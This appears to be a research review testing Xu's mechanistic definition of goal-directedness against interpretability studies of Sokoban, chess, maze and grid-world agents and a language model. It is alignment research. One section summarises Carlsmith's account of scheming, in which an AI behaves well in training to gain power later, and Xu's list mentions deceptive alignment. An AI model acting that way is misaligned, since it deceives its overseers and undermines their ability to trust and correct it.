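The formula measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and the model might stop measuring because it is pursuing that goal. Researchers can't tell from the score alone whether the model has a weak goal of doing the task or a strong goal that competes with it. They might be able to tell by examining the model's internals. Some researchers now use both behavioural and internal evidence, including Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

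### One goal, many mechanisms

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. Their examples don't justify a claim this strong. How well a model fits is a matter of fact, and anyone who scores the mouse with the same variables will get 0.19. Their objections to looking for goals inside a system are more specific.

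One problem with defining goals by what is inside a system is multiple realizability, which means that very different mechanisms can produce the same property. Two animals may both seek cheese using different brain mechanisms, and a single brain may have several mechanisms for seeking it. A method that looks for one internal signature of cheese-seeking will miss the others.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear neural networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds had different positions and spreads in each task. The researchers then trained a probe, a classifier that extracts information from inside a network, to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Once they had enough networks for a reliable result, the probe did no better than chance, and neither did a more flexible, nonlinear probe. They concluded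 that networks do not encode goals directly, and that most pairs of goals cannot be distinguished by looking inside a network.

The experiment can't support so broad a conclusion. The networks were classifiers that took no actions, had no environment to change and did not search for anything, so on Xu's definition they contained no goals for a probe to find. A failed probe also doesn't prove that the information is missing. Rajcic and Søgaard mention that the probes might be at fault, though they doubt it because both kinds failed. But both could fail because shuffling the units in a hidden layer, if the network has one, rearranges the raw weights without changing what the network does. A linear network also amounts to a single weighted sum of its inputs, however many layers it has. Multiplying the layers together gives the boundary that the network draws between the clouds. If the two tasks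 call for different boundaries, this would reveal the task even when the raw weights look like noise. The experiment does show that training a classifier on raw weights can be a poor way to find out what a network has learned.

Xu's definition can also largely answer the general objection, because it doesn't specify how a system must implement its goal or its optimization process. Two chess programs written in different languages can share no code and still both contain a scoring routine and a search. Multiple realizability is a bigger problem for particular methods of detecting goal-directedness, and Rajcic and Søgaard mainly target one of these. Dylan Xu (not Mark Xu) and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers on the activations of networks and treated signs of a sparse training objective, one that rewards few outcomes, as signs of goal-directedness.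 Such a classifier may fail on a network that does the same job differently.

Researchers can rely less on any one signature by changing a suspected goal and observing how the system's behavior changes. If the system starts to pursue something else just as competently, they have found its goal, whatever form it takes. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) proposes intervention tests to distinguish mechanisms that store goal information from the mere appearance of goals. Researchers still have to guess where the goal is before running such tests, and developers may have to search for it again in every new model.

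### Goals that depend on the world outside

Externalism is the view that what a mental state is about depends partly on things outside the mind. Rajcic and Søgaard apply it to a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They also imagine an astronaut who believes she is traveling to the Evening Star. The Evening Star is Venus, so she is traveling to Venus, but nothing in her beliefs would show that. If a goal can be partly outside a system, examining only the inside will not reveal all of it.

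Xu can reply that the mouse's goal is yellow things. The yellow things in the mazes where it learned were cheese, but the mouse will run to a yellow sponge if someone puts one in the maze. This description is more useful for inner alignment because it predicts what the mouse will do in new surroundings. Likewise, calling the maze model's goal "the exit" would hide the problem that it seeks green things.

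The reply leaves a similar difficulty in deciding what the parts inside a system represent. A group of cells in the mouse's brain represents yellow because yellow objects activate it. If the mouse had worn tinted lenses all its life, objects of another color might activate the same cells. Researchers can find the part that guides a system's choices by looking inside the system, but to say what that part represents, they also need to know how the system connects to the world, which Xu's definition does not address.

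The same paper questions whether there must be a stored goal at all, citing El-Gaby and colleagues (2024), who found brain activity in mice that tracks progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that an animal can reach a goal without representing it explicitly, by keeping track of how far along it is in a familiar sequence. This is an alternative to Xu's picture, but a limited one, because a signal for "halfway there" can serve many tasks, and something must still determine which task the animal is doing. That could be a compact goal elsewhere in the brain, or it could be spread over many learned habits.

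### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Joe Carlsmith considers the second possibility in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well during training to gain power later. He calls a system's goal-directedness clean if its thinking divides into a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot, which is close to Xu's definition. He calls it messy if the system pursues goals through a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, with no clear line between what it wants, what it believes and what it can do. He regards this as a spectrum and admits that he is not fully clear about the distinction.

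Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do a task they have never done before, which suggests an engine they can point at new goals. But someone may not want a cookie until they walk past the jar, and then find they have taken one without deciding to. He expects the need to cope with many environments to favor explicit reasoning about means and ends, and the need to perform quickly in a narrow range of environments to favor rules of thumb. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons through every trade, even though the same instincts would fail in a cryptocurrency market.

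His most useful example for testing Xu's definition is about two people who take jobs on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to give his wages to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals and enjoys the work for its own sake. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better, because horror and pity distract Bob and make him gentler with the animals than the job requires. A programmer can give a chess program a new goal without making its search any worse. But Bob's compassion affects how well he works, so developers could not simply replace the goal in a system like him without also changing its abilities.

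Xu's definition can accommodate some of this. He allowed that systems can be more or less mechanistically goal-directed, so a messy system might qualify to a small degree, though he gave no way to measure how separate a goal is from the rest of the system. He could also say that a thoroughly messy system is goal-directed only in its behavior. That is consistent, but it makes the definition less useful for safety. Carlsmith points out that messy systems can still seek power, as humans do, so a developer who looked for a separate goal and found none could not conclude that the system was harmless. This is a more serious problem for Xu than multiple realizability or externalism, because it applies even if researchers become very good at reading what is inside a network.

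The definition may fit better in the case of scheming, the subject of Carlsmith's report. A scheming AI behaves well only because it has calculated that good behavior will bring it power, so it must be ready to drop that behavior when the calculation changes. Some process of reasoning about its real goal has to be able to override its good habits. Carlsmith therefore sees some reason to think that scheming requires cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does, though he offers this only as an intuition.

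## Does goal-directed behavior require goals and search inside?

Xu's definition is about what a system contains, but people mostly see what a system does. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, he tried to connect the two with seven conjectures, which he arranged in a hierarchy. He attached questions to all but the last:

- A system that behaves as if it had a goal will contain a goal and a process that optimizes for it. How likely are mesa-optimizers, and do long-range or large-scale goals make them more likely?
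  - A system that tends to achieve its goal will optimize explicitly. Could a grab-bag of rules of thumb reliably achieve complicated goals in diverse environments instead?
    - A system that achieves its goal efficiently will apply a lot of explicit optimization power. How much "cached optimization" can rules of thumb hold?
    - A system that achieves its goal reliably will have a robust optimization mechanism. What would make a mechanism robust?
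  - A system whose behavior points to one of a few likely goals will represent that goal explicitly. Are simple goals more likely to have an explicit representation, or are they easier to approximate with rules of thumb?
    - A goal that generalizes desirably will use high-level concepts. What is the level of a concept, and what counts as desirable?
    - A goal that is large in scale and covers a long time will be simple. Xu called this one different in flavor, and included it because it helps in estimating the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue another goal later.

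Xu meant all seven claims to hold only under certain assumptions, and suggested that the goal might have to be complicated enough and the environment diverse enough. Without such a condition, the claims are easy to refute, since a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without searching for anything. But he did not say how complicated the goal or how diverse the environment must be, so a defender can dismiss almost any counterexample as too simple.

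The general idea is older than Xu's conjectures. *Agent structure problem*, a short history of the idea, mentions a 2019 post in which Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. Garrabrant did not count a giant lookup table as a direct counterexample, because filling in the table might require something with an agent-like architecture. Xu's conjectures are stricter because they place the goal and the search inside the system itself.

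### Goals without search

Two robots can illustrate Xu's maze-solvers, one that uses rules of thumb and one that searches. The first always keeps its right hand on the wall. The second does depth-first search, taking the rightmost untried passage at each junction and backing up when it reaches a dead end or a place it has already visited. In a maze of corridors without loops, the two make exactly the same moves. If there is a loop, the first may circle it forever, while the second backs up and tries another passage.

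This supports Shimi's objection that two such solvers will differ in some maze, and it shows why Xu wanted diverse environments. Each new kind of maze makes more rules of thumb fail, and Xu's conjecture is, in effect, that only programs that search will succeed in every kind.

A system can also have an explicit goal and no search. Imagine a robot that moves on a grid without walls and stores the position of its goal. If the goal is farther right, the robot moves right, and it has similar rules for the other three directions. When the goal is five squares to the right and two up, the robot arrives in seven moves, the fewest possible, without comparing any routes. Changing the stored position sends it to the new position, again in the fewest possible moves. A U-shaped wall in its way would trap it, because getting around the wall requires temporarily moving away from the goal. Finding a goal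 inside a system therefore does not show that the system searches, so researchers have to test for each separately.

### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that sufficiently flexible behavior requires knowledge of how the environment works. Their agent takes a goal as input and chooses actions without randomness. It can always see the state of its environment and can get from any state to any other. The environment has finitely many states, at least two available actions and rules that never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

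Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Someone who can only give the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 when n is 101, and about 0.0075 when n is 10,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. The questioner tells the agent to pull the lever 100 times. The agent succeeds if it starts with action A and the door opens at most k times, or if it starts with action B and the door opens more than k times. A capable agent will choose whichever is more likely. The questioner repeats this for every k from 0 to 100 and notes when the agent switches from B to A. If it switches near 70, the lever works about 70 percent of the time.

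The method also worked under weaker conditions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers could recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or cannot see everything. For agents that choose partly at random, δ must be below one half and the error bound is looser.

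The theorem does not prove any of Xu's conjectures. The agent is given its goals from outside, so the theorem does not show whether it has goals of its own. Richens and colleagues note that they proved the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their method does not examine the agent's internals, so it would recover the same probabilities from a planner and from an enormous table of stored answers. They also proved that an agent that only has to succeed at the next step needs no world model.

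### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues examined the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text picture of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. The model reasoned in writing before each move. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to dense mazes, with 10 grids of each kind and 10 attempts at each grid.

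All of the model's moves were optimal in grids without walls, where reducing the distance to the goal is enough. Accuracy fell as the task started to require search, to 66.6 percent in the densest mazes. This pattern would appear if the model relied on the simple rule, but also if it searched and made more mistakes on harder mazes.

Some of the model's moves had little to do with the stated goal. When Arghal and colleagues added a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs. When one of two equally short routes passed a useless key, the model collected the key 67.3 percent of the time. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

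The researchers then trained probes to identify what was on each square from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. On grids 11 squares wide, a nonlinear probe labeled 75.7 percent of squares correctly and a linear one 39.1 percent. The decoded maps were imprecise, and several squares around the true goal were also labeled as the goal. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, an average of 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But a wrong move can fit an imprecise map by chance, since often two of the four possible moves are optimal. Overall, the model's moves fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

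The evidence for long plans is weak. A decoder predicting the next ten moves at once got the first one right 66.5 percent of the time when it used activations from after the model's reasoning. The best result for getting the first five moves all right was 7.3 percent, and for the first seven it was 3.8 percent. Guessing would get all five right about 0.1 percent of the time, so the activations contain some information about later moves, but not much. With activations from before the reasoning, the decoder got only 41.5 percent of first moves right. The model may therefore do much of its searching in the written text, where a probe of its activations would miss it.

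A probe can also pick up information that a model never uses. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues tried activation patching, replacing some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the goal or the agent had been moved. This changed the model's choices only when they patched every layer at once, so they did not find a particular place where the model stores the map it acts on.

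Even a successful patch would not have shown that the model has a lasting goal of its own. The prompt contained the goal's position, so decoding that position shows only that the model had encoded its instructions. A lasting goal would have to persist when the prompt gave a different goal or none.

### Planning in Sokoban networks

The closest test of explicit optimization comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in search algorithm or model of the game. Networks of this design solve more levels if they get extra time before their first move, which suggests planning but does not prove it.

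For each square of the board, a probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network replaced those that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five moves, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

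The researchers also changed the network's plans to see whether its behavior would change too. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations so that the network represented the short route as unused and the long one as its next step. The agent then walked the long way in up to 98.8 percent of cases. It pushed a box the long way in up to 80.6 percent of cases, compared with 4.1 percent when the researchers made random changes of similar size in the same layer.

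*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the algorithm in a similar network. The network's memory consists of channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. A high number in a "push right" channel means the network plans to push a box right from that square. Certain weights then raise the number on the next square, which extends the route forward from a box or backward from a target. Walls produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. When the researchers erased the contents of the 59 channels that hold routes, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. The network had trained only on boards 10 squares wide, but it solved one 40 squares wide after the researchers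 multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4.

This process generates options, discards the ones that fail and picks one of the rest, which is explicit optimization. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist. They are right about the search, but the network's goal is harder to isolate. Some channels record where the targets are, but the tendency to bring boxes to them and the preference for short routes both seem to lie in the same weights that build the routes. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, yet the numbers along a route do not reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route because that route is the first to connect a box to a target, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer one. Giving this network a different goal would probably require changing its search as well.

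Sokoban is also a favorable case for finding planning, because players who do not plan do badly and because the network's memory has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they left open whether agents in general learn to plan.

### Look-ahead in chess and language

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a separate search program, but the network plays well by itself. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports that in difficult positions the network represents moves it would make later, and that disturbing these representations affects which move it chooses now. The paper did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which is what a search would do. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*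 (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies a lot between positions.

The network learned to choose moves by imitating the results of the separate search program, so it is a good example of what Xu called cached optimization. It learned habits as well as look-ahead, and the habits sometimes override the look-ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network's intermediate layers had found the winning move but its final output was a different, usually quieter move, even though the look-ahead was working normally. When the researchers reduced the effect of the opponent's threats on the network's choice, it solved 71.7 percent of these puzzles. Xu's conjectures are about inferring structure from behavior, so this does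 not refute them, but it means that developers who find a search inside a system cannot assume that the search controls what the system does.

There is less evidence of internal planning in language models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes representations that are compatible with planning, which a probe can find, from those that affect the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) similarly requires that a representation cause the model both to write a later word and to prepare for it. A probe's predictions are not enough, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 already represents "accountant", which leads it to write "an" rather than "a". Smaller versions often got this wrong. When writing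 rhyming couplets, the models often chose a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead. Planning improved with size, and the best current models are far more capable than these, so they may plan better than these results suggest.

### Learned goals

A network that isn't told where to go is a better place to look for a learned goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner. The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese. They could often send the network to a different part of the maze by changing just one of 32,768 activations.

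This supports the idea that a system with an apparent goal represents it explicitly, but the representation was not compact. Moving the cheese itself redirected the network more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too. The network also had two competing goals. The researchers used three measures of distance to predict which one it would pursue, and were right in 82.4 percent of mazes. Always guessing the cheese would have been right in 71.4 percent.

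In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested how such goals generalize. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then let them choose between pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar. By giving each object a single score for each agent, they could predict, for 89.7 percent of held-out pairs, which object the agent would choose more often. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences in situations their training had not covered. But those preferences depended on visible features, shape more than color, and preferences from early training persisted after the agents had trained on a different goal. This evidence is purely behavioral, so it does not show how the agents represented these preferences.

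### How the conjectures stand

| Conjecture | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Goal-directed behavior implies a goal and an optimization process inside | Partly supports it. The Sokoban networks search, but nobody has found a goal in them that is separate from the search. |
| Achieving a goal implies explicit optimization | Supports it in Sokoban and, less firmly, in chess. The open grid is a counterexample, though perhaps too simple to count under Xu's assumptions. |
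| Efficiency implies a lot of explicit optimization power | Cuts against it weakly. The open-grid rule is perfectly efficient without search, and nobody has measured how much of the chess network's strength comes from look-ahead. |
| Reliability implies a robust optimization mechanism | Supports it weakly. The Sokoban search can work on much larger boards after an adjustment, but habits can override look-ahead in chess, and "robust" has no definition. |
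| An apparent goal implies an explicit representation of it | Partly supports it. The maze network tracks the cheese, but in many places at once and alongside a competing goal. |
| Desirable generalization implies high-level concepts | Does not reach it. Brown and Young's agents generalized by shape and color, but nobody has compared them with agents whose goals use high-level concepts. |
| Large, long-term goals are simple | Does not reach it. All of these experiments used small, short tasks. |
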